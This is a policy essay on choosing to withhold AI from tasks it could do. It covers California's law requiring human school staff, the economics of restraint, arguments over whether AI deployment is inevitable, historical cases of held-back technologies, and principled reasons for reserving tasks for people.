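# Choosing to Withhold AI from Tasks It Could Do, and How Limits on Automation Are Governed

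## What it means to withhold AI from a task

From January 1, 2027, everyone who works in a California public school, as an employee or a contractor, must be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The law bars AI systems from holding these jobs even though they can already do part of the work, such as tutoring, marking and drafting lesson plans. The California Assembly Committee on Education (2026) cited figures showing that more than half of students and more than half of educators used AI for school in 2025.

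To withhold AI from a task is to decide not to use it for something it could do at acceptable quality and cost. Legislatures, hospitals, law firms, AI developers and unions in contract negotiations can all make that decision. Supporters disagree about the reasons for such limits, while some critics consider the limits unwise and others think they are impossible to keep.

### Automation, augmentation and withholding

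*Automation* means having a machine do a task in place of a person. *Augmentation* means having a machine help a person who still does the task or decides its outcome. Both terms apply to individual tasks, and a job usually includes many of them. A teacher, for example, explains fractions, marks tests, takes the register and notices when a child has stopped eating lunch. A school can automate the marking, augment the explaining and leave the rest entirely to the teacher.

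The California law is an example of *task reservation*, a rule that a human must perform a given task or hold a given post. This law applies to whole posts. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2148*, lists kinds of staff, from principals to school nurses, but no classroom tasks. The law still allows augmentation, and the California Senate Committee on Education (2026) expected schools to keep using technology as a support tool.

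In *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated*, a theoretical paper on how organisations adopt AI, Frimpong (2026) distinguishes how intensively an organisation automates from how much human judgment it retains, rather than placing organisations on a single scale from all-human to all-machine. Either can change without the other. One benefits office might have software handle nine-tenths of its paperwork and still leave every refusal to an experienced officer. Another might use hardly any software but have its clerks follow a script that leaves no room for judgment.

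Withholding AI from a task means choosing not to use it when it could do the task. A firm that keeps people on a task because the software fails at it is not withholding AI. The nearest published idea is *algorithmic resignation*, which *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) describes as an organisation's deliberate choice to limit algorithmic help in favour of unaided human decisions. The measures range from barring access to an AI system's output to adding a warning label or a nudge. In one of the paper's examples, a law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but forbid it in dealings with clients. Several of the paper's grounds for resignation concern performance, such as when the system is given a case unlike its training data, or when its users rely on it and decide worse than they would alone. Those grounds weaken as systems improve. The harder case is when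 AI would do the task acceptably and someone still declines to use it.

An objection is *performance-based* if it would fade once AI did the task well enough, and *principle-based* if it would persist however well AI did it. People often confuse the two. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of the UK civil service, had a language model decide which of a team's tasks it could automate. Under the study's instructions, a task "cannot" go to a machine if it needs someone physically present, trust from a continuing human relationship, or a specific person's accountability or legal authority. The need for physical presence reflects a limit of current software, whereas the need for legal authority comes from laws that Parliament could change. A task that requires a minister's signature can't be automated only because people have decided that a minister should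 sign.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The difference between what AI cannot do and what it should not do matters more now because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, such as one half. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every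 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days. For a growing amount of work, anyone who wants a person to keep doing it needs a reason other than AI's inability to do it.

In many cases, people still don't use AI for a task because it can't do the task well enough. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no algorithm can score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside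 OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The question of whether to withhold AI already arises for work with checkable answers, and it will arise later for work that depends on judgment. That order is awkward because many of the tasks people most want to reserve for humans, such as teaching a child or sentencing a defendant, depend heavily on judgment. For those tasks, it may still be enough to object that AI doesn't do them well enough, and as long as it is, nobody has to find out whether they would also object on principle.

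### Where restraint can act

People can withhold AI at four stages. A developer can decline to build a system. The developer can also build it but decline to release it, or offer it only through a service the company controls rather than as an *open-weight model*, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run it. Once a system is available, a regulator or an industry can keep it out of a sector, such as schools or courts. Finally, an organisation that uses the system every day can still refuse to assign it a particular task.

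Different people make the decisions at each point. OpenAI says people there still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A head teacher has no say in these developer decisions, but can decide who writes the end-of-year reports.

The points also differ in precision. A decision not to develop a model rules out every use of it, good and bad, while a rule that the model may not dismiss employees rules out only that use. An argument for restraint at one point therefore seldom applies unchanged at another. For example, someone can welcome the development of a model that detects cancers and object to having it break the news to patients. This report focuses on deployment in a sector and the assignment of particular tasks, since those are the main points at which AI is withheld from tasks it could do. It also covers development and release because what a developer holds back limits what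 a school or a bank can choose to use.

### Forms of limit

A *prohibition* keeps AI out of a task altogether. Task reservation has much the same effect but is worded as a requirement that humans do the task. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a batch of new laws, including a rule of this kind that requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people.

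A *human-decision requirement* lets AI contribute but requires a person to make or confirm the decision. Under the same laws, employers may not rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. A similar companion rule bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. How much these rules restrict depends heavily on how "only" and "fully" are interpreted. Bhatt and Sargeant point out that under European data protection law, a decision can count as solely automated even with a person involved, if that person cannot influence the link between the automated processing and the final decision.

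*Delay* keeps AI out of a task until a set date or until some condition is met, as when a hospital waits for trial results before adopting a diagnostic tool. Delay is attractive because rules tend to trail technology, sometimes by many years. Bhatt and Sargeant write that Britain introduced speed limits three years after cars became fast enough to be dangerous, and that video game ratings came 18 years after parents began to worry about violence in games.

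The remaining form is a *price*, which leaves the choice with the user but makes automation more expensive through a tax, a fee or exposure to damages. Under an *automation tax*, for instance, a firm pays a charge on each task it moves from a person to a machine.

Improvements in AI affect these forms of withholding differently. A prohibition stands until someone repeals it. A delay is designed to end, so it suits the objection that AI doesn't yet perform well enough, but it does little for someone who objects on principle. A fixed charge becomes a weaker deterrent as the savings from using AI grow. A charge of $10 a task deters a firm that would save $8, but not one that would save $12. A requirement that a human make the decision can keep the same wording while the person's actual role shrinks to almost nothing.

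### Three senses of "voluntary"

People often call restraint voluntary without saying who is free to choose it. A law firm that keeps AI away from its clients when no rule requires it is making its own choice. If it would do so regardless of what its rivals did, that is *unilateral restraint*. Much of the advice on the subject is for a single decision-maker of this kind. *When Not to Automate* (2026), for example, offers organisations a formal protocol for preserving human roles.

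An agreement is voluntary in another sense. Several firms, or an employer and a union, enter it freely but then have obligations to each other, so no party can drop out as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A society can also choose restraint through its laws, which makes the limit voluntary for the electorate but compulsory for everyone it covers. For example, California's choice in 2026 will require its school districts to hire humans in 2027. Agreements and laws are both forms of *coordinated restraint*, in which several actors hold back together.

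### Why one firm's restraint may not be enough

Whether an actor can hold back alone without losing too much depends on how its rivals' decisions affect it. Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn a profit of 10 with their present staff. Either can automate and save 4 in wages, but the workers it lays off were customers of both firms, and their lost spending costs each firm 3. If both automate, the lost spending costs each firm 6.

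| | B keeps its staff | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its staff | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 11 |
| A automates | A earns 11, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If only A automates, A saves 4, loses 3 and ends with 11. B saves nothing, also loses 3 and ends with 7. The 3 that A's decision costs B is an *externality*, an effect of a decision on someone other than the person or firm making it. It is a *demand externality* because it occurs through customers' spending.

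If B keeps its staff, A earns 11 by automating and 10 by not automating. If B automates, A earns 8 by automating and 7 by not. A earns one more by automating in either case, so automating is its *dominant strategy*, the choice that serves a player best whatever the other does. B's payoffs are the same. Both firms therefore automate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept their staff. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which every player follows a dominant strategy and all end up worse off than if all had done the opposite. Automation beyond what the two firms would have chosen jointly is called *over-automation*.

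With a saving of 4, the dilemma appears only if one firm's automation costs each firm more than 2 and less than 4. If the loss is only 1, both firms end with 12 when both automate, which is more than the 10 they started with. If the loss is 5, a firm that automates alone falls from 10 to 9, so it has no reason to automate. Competition alone therefore does not prove that firms automate too much. The harm to others must also be shown to fall in the damaging range, which formal models of competing firms try to do. The table counts only profits and leaves out the workers' lost wages and any fall in prices, so "worse off" here refers only to the two firms.

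Within the damaging range, restraint by one firm alone works poorly. If A keeps its staff while B automates, A earns 7 and B's workers still lose their jobs. An agreement to keep staff would raise both firms' earnings to 10, but each could then gain 1 by breaking it, so the parties need a way to detect and penalize cheating. A law can ban automating the task, or a charge can change the incentives. With a charge of 2, A would earn 9 by automating instead of 10 by keeping its staff if B kept its own, and 6 instead of 7 if B automated, so keeping staff becomes the dominant strategy.

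Many settings lack this structure. A criminal court that refuses to let software sentence defendants loses no business to the court in the next county, so it can keep refusing even if other courts do not.

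## Is deployment inevitable? The argument and the historical record

People who believe that AI's spread is inevitable would reply that most institutions, unlike that court, have competitors and must use what those competitors use. If they are right, even good reasons for leaving a task to humans hardly matter, because nobody will be able to act on them for long.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest recent version of this case. Their essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. It comes down to three premises:

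1. AI that can do a person's whole job brings large gains to whoever uses it.
2. Many firms and governments could build or adopt it, and none of them controls the rest.
3. Those who abstain fall behind those who adopt.

If the gains are large and nobody controls all the potential users, somebody will deploy the technology. If abstaining also carries a penalty, everyone else must follow or shrink. This is the two-firm dilemma on a global scale, with both countries and companies as players.

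The evidence for inevitability comes partly from the history of invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would still have had telephones without Bell. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials before they had any contact with each other.

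Barnett and colleagues also answer the obvious counterexamples. Many countries restrict nuclear power, but coal, gas and hydroelectricity do about the same job at about the same price, so the restriction costs little. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They argue that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, but they think forgoing it entirely is impossible.

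Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the New York Times reporter Cade Metz a cruder version of the argument in 2019. "Technology happens because it is possible," he said, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, according to Metz's profile, which also ran in the NZ Herald (2023). This version leaves out the gains from deployment and the pressure from rivals, and many possible technologies are never developed. Metz also reported that OpenAI's contracts with investors let its board shut the technology down at any time, which is useful only if one company's restraint can make a difference.

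Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, bases its argument on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous beff, starts from the hypothesis that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Beff sees life, intelligence and capitalism as products of that tendency, and holds that the future favours whatever captures energy best. Beff argues that regulators cannot steer the process because they see only part of a chaotic system and model it too simply.

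The point about regulators' ignorance is serious, but it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. We can learn almost nothing from the physics at the scale on which people make decisions. A hospital could keep software out of end-of-life conversations for the next fifty years without contradicting a tendency of matter over billions of years.

### What the critics answer

Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, treats the claim that AI will inevitably dominate as the latest case of technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it. He points out that AI companies profit when the public believes this claim. That is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. His better evidence is that school districts across the United States began banning phones as evidence of harm to teenagers came in, even though phones and social media had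 seemed a fixed part of teenage life for about 15 years.

He also argued in 2024 that firms had yet to show much productivity gain from AI. He concedes that a country has a compelling reason to keep up with rivals who are building autonomous weapons, although he thinks this reasoning makes people overlook arms control.

Eisikovits is mostly concerned with where people adopt AI, while the journalist Garrison Lovely asks whether anyone has to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. In a Guardian article that he excerpts in his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely quotes an accelerationist manifesto ("This engine cannot be stopped") and answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices, which people have redirected before. Even if he turned out to be wrong and someone did build the machine, a school could still refuse to use it.

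The most detailed reply to Mechanize is Drago's *Technocalvinism*, which argues that the thesis is unfalsifiable. Whenever a society goes without some technology, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, though they had loads to move and people to push them. Drago also finds it odd that a company should recruit engineers to bring about the inevitable. This objection is weakened by the view of Barnett and colleagues that people can change the speed of automation but not where it ends. But if people can speed automation up, they can presumably also slow it down, and a thirty-year delay would cover most of a working life. The researcher Jan Kulveit adds that the thesis does not allow for humanity becoming better at acting together.

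Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that someone will use a technology that works, which is usually true. The second is that everyone must use it for everything it can do, which follows only where abstaining puts people at a disadvantage. A software company that writes all its code by hand may well be at a disadvantage, but a criminal court that doesn't use AI is not. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the related point that AI is already widely used, but people still design its uses.

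### Technologies that people delayed or dropped

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys cases in which people held back from a technology. He separates technologies that arrived late from those that someone envisaged and then abandoned.

His causes of delay vary widely. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in 1900s America, then lost out partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, and early investment in other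 approaches to AI may have set neural networks back by decades. Only the firearms ban clearly involved a decision not to use a working technology. The other cases count against the idea that invention follows promptly once the ingredients are there, but they give little guidance to anyone who wants to hold AI back on purpose.

The abandoned projects are more relevant to whether deployment is inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

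Nuclear weapons are therefore evidence for both sides. Barnett and colleagues are right that some countries built these decisive weapons, as the inevitability argument predicts. Maas is also right that more countries explored building them but stopped, and those countries were able to do without them. Some had powerful allies to protect them, so going without was less risky than it might have been.

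Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones that nobody built. When they hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. That is a fair warning, but his own list has the opposite bias because he collected examples of restraint. Without a matching count of technologies that people tried and failed to stop, the list can't show how often restraint succeeds. He also admits that motives are hard to establish. Cost helped end the nuclear-powered aircraft project, for instance, and dropping a bad investment is different from choosing to withhold a technology.

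### Three expensive refusals

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases where that excuse doesn't apply, in which actors could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three of these cases.

According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of geoengineering, would cost $1–10 billion a year and could avert climate damage worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet nobody does it. Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the idea. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments still haven't followed, because most climate scientists oppose them, funders listen to those scientists, and environmental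 groups campaigned against the two attempts made after 2010. Governments decline to act because nobody has done the experiments.

The trillions would be spread across the whole world, though, so no single actor could collect them. Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city would do as well or better by building levees. The restraint has not been complete, either. In April 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide over Baja California, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes. The release broke a taboo, but it was far too small to cool the planet.

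France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy has run none since 1990. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl accident, and 94% rejected a revival after Fukushima. The United States never decided against it, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, until reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, at $20 per megawatt-hour. Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 early deaths a year. The $20 saving assumes that different rules would bring American building costs down towards South Korea's, which are about a quarter as high, so the $16 billion is a rough guide at best. The figures for Germany are more reliable. Closing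 half its reactors added about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and carbon damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year, while reducing waste and accident risk by the equivalent of $0.2 billion a year.

Heninger's remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part, but the only trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. If American deaths are assumed to be spread evenly over the pandemic, those two months would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 lives. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only about 20,000. A separate study, reported in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated the time saved at one to eight months.

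Pfizer and Moderna stood to earn billions from an earlier vaccine launch, but the ethics boards that review medical research had no share in those profits. Boards are blamed when they approve a trial that goes wrong and get little credit when one goes well. They slowed the use of challenge trials but did not stop it, and researchers have run such trials for dozens of diseases.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says the main weakness of all three cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. If the gains would have been spread across the public, perhaps nobody was very tempted. He still thinks social norms have real force, especially when they back up enforceable rules. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have risked going out of business as well as being fined.

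### Petrol pumps, train crews and cockpits

In these three cases people restrained whole technologies. What California has done with its schools is closer to reserving one job for a person even though equipment that could replace that person is readily available.

New Jersey has required attendants to pump drivers' petrol since 1949. Self-service resembles automation in that it removes a paid worker, although the customer takes over part of the work. Legislators cited safety and the cost to consumers of a switch to self-service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Other states began lifting similar bans in the 1980s, and their drivers have pumped their own petrol since then, which should be enough evidence that self-service is safe.

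The rule has lasted longer than the safety argument for it, although by 2022 station owners almost unanimously backed repeal because they couldn't hire attendants. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that he had to close in the middle of the day. Some owners cut their prices to show drivers what self-service would save, but WHYY's *Some N.J. gas stations lower price to demonstrate self-serve savings* reports that legislative leaders doubted the savings would reach motorists. A Rutgers poll cited in News 12's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state* (2023) found that 73% of residents didn't want to pump their own petrol. Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* reports that Craig Coughlin, the Speaker of the state Assembly, has said no repeal bill will come to a vote while he holds the post, because thousands of attendants would lose their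 jobs.

A senator introduced the latest repeal bill in January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047* (2026). The ban was still in force that July, when Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, complained that it was keeping Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of giant travel stops, out of the state.

Oregon, the only state besides New Jersey with a general ban on self-service gas, ended its ban in August 2023. The new law still requires each station to keep at least one attendant and to have no more self-service pumps than attended ones, according to Gothamist's *New Jersey is now the only state where you can’t pump* (2023). Oregon had already allowed self-service in some areas, so its drivers and legislators could see how it worked locally before the ban ended. New Jersey has never had such a trial.

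Rules on train crews have been less stable. American freight trains usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Railways in much of Europe run freight with only a driver, and the mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains across Western Australia with nobody aboard. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, proposed a two-person rule in 2016, three years after a runaway oil train with a one-man crew killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. It dropped the proposal in 2019, saying the evidence didn't support it. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and in April 2024 the agency adopted a rule that requires a second crew member on most trains, with exceptions. Rail unions supported the rule and the large railways opposed it. The agency's position changed with the party in the White House, so the rule's survival depends a good deal on elections.

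American airlines must put at least two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot flies most of a typical flight. Airliners once also carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, and airlines dropped each as equipment took over the work. Pilots' unions fought hardest to keep the flight engineer. In 1981 a presidential task force judged that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and airlines dropped the position. Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

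That objection is about performance, so the second pilot is not yet an example of withholding in the strict sense. When the equipment improves, the second pilot may be removed, as the flight engineer was. Petrol attendants have lasted longer than flight engineers did, despite a weaker safety case, because their defenders no longer rely on safety.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

Maas himself is cautious about this. He observes that countries and companies have found it easier to hold back alone when a technology needed a long programme of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Unlike a half-built nuclear aircraft, a half-finished AI system earns money by writing emails and computer code for paying customers, and that income funds the next system. AI also lacks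 many of the features that allowed states to agree to ban certain weapons.

Those are obstacles to stopping development, and most of Maas's abandoned projects were development projects. Geoengineering belongs with them because opponents stopped it at the research stage. Nuclear power, challenge trials, self-service petrol and train crews concern deployment: the technology existed, people elsewhere were using it, and a rule barred it from a particular place or slowed its use. Self-service petrol met only one of Maas's favourable conditions, public dislike. It was cheap, profitable and on sale in every neighbouring state, yet New Jersey has banned it for 77 years.

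Deployment rules seem easier to maintain when they cover all competitors and violations are easy to see. The ban on self-service petrol binds every station in the state, so no owner loses business to a rival across the street, and drivers are unlikely to cross a state line just to pump their own petrol. An inspector can also see a self-service pump from the road. Much AI use meets neither condition. A company can buy its accounting from another country, and a legal brief looks the same whether a lawyer or an AI drafted it. Korzekwa raises the same detection problem for AI development, since a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine. Some proposals therefore limit computing power, which is easier to count.

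Rule-breaking does less damage to a limit on deployment than to a ban on development. If one powerful system could endanger the whole world, as Korzekwa considers possible, a ban on building it fails the first time somebody evades it. But if one school in twenty breaks a rule against replacing teachers with software, the pupils in the other nineteen still have human teachers.

None of the people deciding in these cases faced a quick and overwhelming loss to a rival, which is the situation Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Attended petrol costs each driver little, and a second pilot's salary is a small part of the cost of a flight. The $16 billion that the United States gives up by forgoing nuclear power is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, and other fuels meet the demand. The public lost far more from the refusal of challenge trials than from any of the other refusals, but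 the review boards that held the trials back lost almost nothing. Korzekwa expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering, so more of those who hold back will bear the loss themselves.

People who argue that any nation refusing AI will fall far behind treat the choice as all or nothing, but a country could use AI throughout its factories, laboratories and offices and still insist on human teachers and judges. Such a country would forgo AI's gains only on the tasks it reserved for people. Those forgone gains would grow as it reserved more tasks and as the AI that could do them became cheaper.

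## Reasons to keep a task for people, and reasons against

A country that deliberately gives up the gains from automating a task should be able to explain what it gets in return. Supporters of limits usually cite accountability for grave decisions, care that matters because a person gives it, human skill as a backup, or the influence people have over institutions that depend on them.

It helps to sort these reasons by asking whether each objection would still apply if the system did the task perfectly. Here "perfectly" means with perfect results, so that every verdict is correct, every patient recovers and the software never breaks down. If it also meant doing the task as a person would, no machine could qualify, and the test couldn't distinguish between objections. Objections based on principle would still apply, and can support reserving the task for people permanently. Objections based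 on performance support only a delay, although some delays could last for decades, and whoever raises such an objection should be able to say what level of performance would end the delay.

### Judging, punishing and killing

When a court imprisons someone or a soldier shoots them, that person or their family can demand an explanation from whoever made the decision. If the explanation is bad, they can hope to see the decision-maker dismissed or punished. Nobody can hold a machine to account in this way, so a person should make the decision. The argument is strongest for criminal sentences and lethal force, and weaker for deportation, dismissal from a job and the refusal of benefits.

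A person can answer for a decision without making it. A minister answers for officials she has never met, and a factory owner pays when a machine injures a worker. A legislature could likewise make a named official answer for every criminal sentence that software passes. A wrongly convicted person would presumably also rather have had the right verdict than someone to blame for the wrong one. A perfect court would make no mistakes to answer for, so the need for accountability justifies only delaying the use of software in court.

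Legitimacy is a reason to keep a task for people even when a machine would do it better. Most jurors have never weighed evidence before, and countries that use juries don't choose them for their accuracy. On one view, the authority to lock people up belongs to a community whose members live under the same law, and they cannot hand it to something that doesn't, even if its verdicts would be better. One reply is that the community could vote for machine courts, much as it accepts speed cameras. That is convincing for a parking fine but much less so for life imprisonment, and it is hard to draw a principled line between the two.

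*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, an online essay against building human-level AI, counts life-and-death and judicial decisions as "inappropriate automation" because AI is likely to violate moral or legal principles in making them. Because this reason depends on violations being likely, it leaves open whether people should keep these decisions if an AI system never violated those principles.

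Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) focuses more on who decides. It calls for clear rules on where AI may replace human decision-makers, and objects to companies deciding this alone or together with the government. That objection would also apply if the AI worked perfectly. But it requires only that the public decide whether to allow machine judges, and the public might decide to allow them.

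Leaving decisions about killing to people can be difficult in war. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time to deliberate. The principle is easier to keep when there is time to think, as when a commander chooses a particular person to kill.

### Weizenbaum on judges and therapists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled that its users believed the computer was intelligent. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* became a classic argument for keeping computers out of work they could do. *What computers shouldn't do*, from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he would have withheld from computers.

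In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer might reach. His case for keeping some tasks for people did not depend on computers being unintelligent. He thought their intelligence would remain alien, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does.

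Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the central passage of Weizenbaum's book, which says that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is an objection of principle. A few lines later Weizenbaum gave a different reason, which is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this a reason for delay that would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, so people who quote Weizenbaum in support of a permanent ban have to rely on the first objection.

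The first sentence is also harder to defend. It depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as calculation, which people can program, and choosing as something that takes judgment and draws on things like emotion. Suppose a machine passes the same sentence on a defendant as a good judge would, and gives the same sound reasons. Weizenbaum would still object that the machine had not lived a human life. The defendant might share that objection, or might care only about the reasons.

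McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm the cure did. He wrote that many surgeons, after years of treating patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would similarly lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do great damage to the culture.

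This is a prediction about what happens to patients, and researchers could check it by following people who use machine therapists. If the patients kept their self-respect, the objection would be much weaker. Weizenbaum partly protected it from such evidence by saying he couldn't see how such a system could cure anyone in a full enough sense of "cure". By that definition, the machine fails whatever the patients report. McCarthy agreed that nobody should build a computer therapist yet, but disagreed with Weizenbaum about whether anyone ever should. His objection was about performance, since he thought the work was premature until people understood the mind better.

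A simpler version of the argument still holds even if the AI system is perfect. When a friend sits with you in hospital, you value her visit partly because she gave up her afternoon, and a machine could say all the same things without giving up anything. If you didn't know it was a machine, someone would have deceived you. The same applies to a letter of condolence, an apology and perhaps some nursing of the dying. Brookings makes a similar point about teaching, saying that AI would deprive pupils of an "encounter". It also warns that they may lose curiosity and creativity, but that is a claim about results, which schools could measure.

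The argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters often want. Many people go to a therapist to stop having panic attacks and don't much mind whether the therapist is a person or an AI, while others value the human company. A right to see a human therapist would protect the second group without taking anything from the first.

Weizenbaum's judgements about particular technologies also show how such limits can go wrong. Stephen Downes thinks Weizenbaum argued well for moral limits on science but finds his criteria for setting them weaker. The criteria were disgust and the prospect of irreversible, partly unforeseeable side effects. Weizenbaum's example of the second was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping. His fear was reasonable, but a ban would also have deprived deaf people of live captions. The criterion is also too broad, because almost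 every important technology has side effects that nobody can fully foresee or reverse.

### Skill in case systems fail

Pilots who never fly by hand get worse at it, and a doctor who has always had software to read scans may never learn to read them. If the system then fails or an attacker disables it, nobody can take over. This argument applies to flying, surgery, diagnosis, running a power grid and any other task where a failure does harm before engineers can repair the system.

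Green (2025), in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, distinguishes deskilling from dependency. Deskilling happens when AI takes over a job and the people who did it lose the skill. Dependency can arise without deskilling, when AI does something no human could do and people come to need it. Green thinks accepting these losses is probably worthwhile in most cases, but he worries about a world in which people depend on AI for nearly everything. He argues that people there would choose only their ends and never the means, and would in effect be enslaved to the machines.

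If the argument is that people are needed as a backup, it fails the test, because a perfect system would never need one. Even with imperfect systems, it rarely justifies reserving a whole task. An airline can keep its pilots in practice with simulators and a certain number of manual landings. A hospital that lets software read nearly all its scans could give each radiologist fifty a week to read unaided. A harder problem is that people may stop learning a skill long before a machine replaces it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, whose wider argument comes next, use the term *anticipatory disinvestment* for what happens when students avoid a trade they expect AI to take over and employers stop training for it. A rule that protects today's radiologists doesn't stop medical students from choosing another specialty.

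Green's point about freedom still holds, because a master with a perfect servant is just as dependent. Yet most people already depend on others for food, plumbing and phones, and few of them feel enslaved. Green answers that when you delegate a job to a person, someone still knows how to do it and can explain it. That seems right, but it supports preserving each skill somewhere in society, which may take a few hundred practitioners rather than a rule covering everyone.

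Who owns the system also matters. Even if a machine works perfectly, its owner can raise the price or switch it off, which gives the owner dangerous power over people who have no alternative.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend that worry to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
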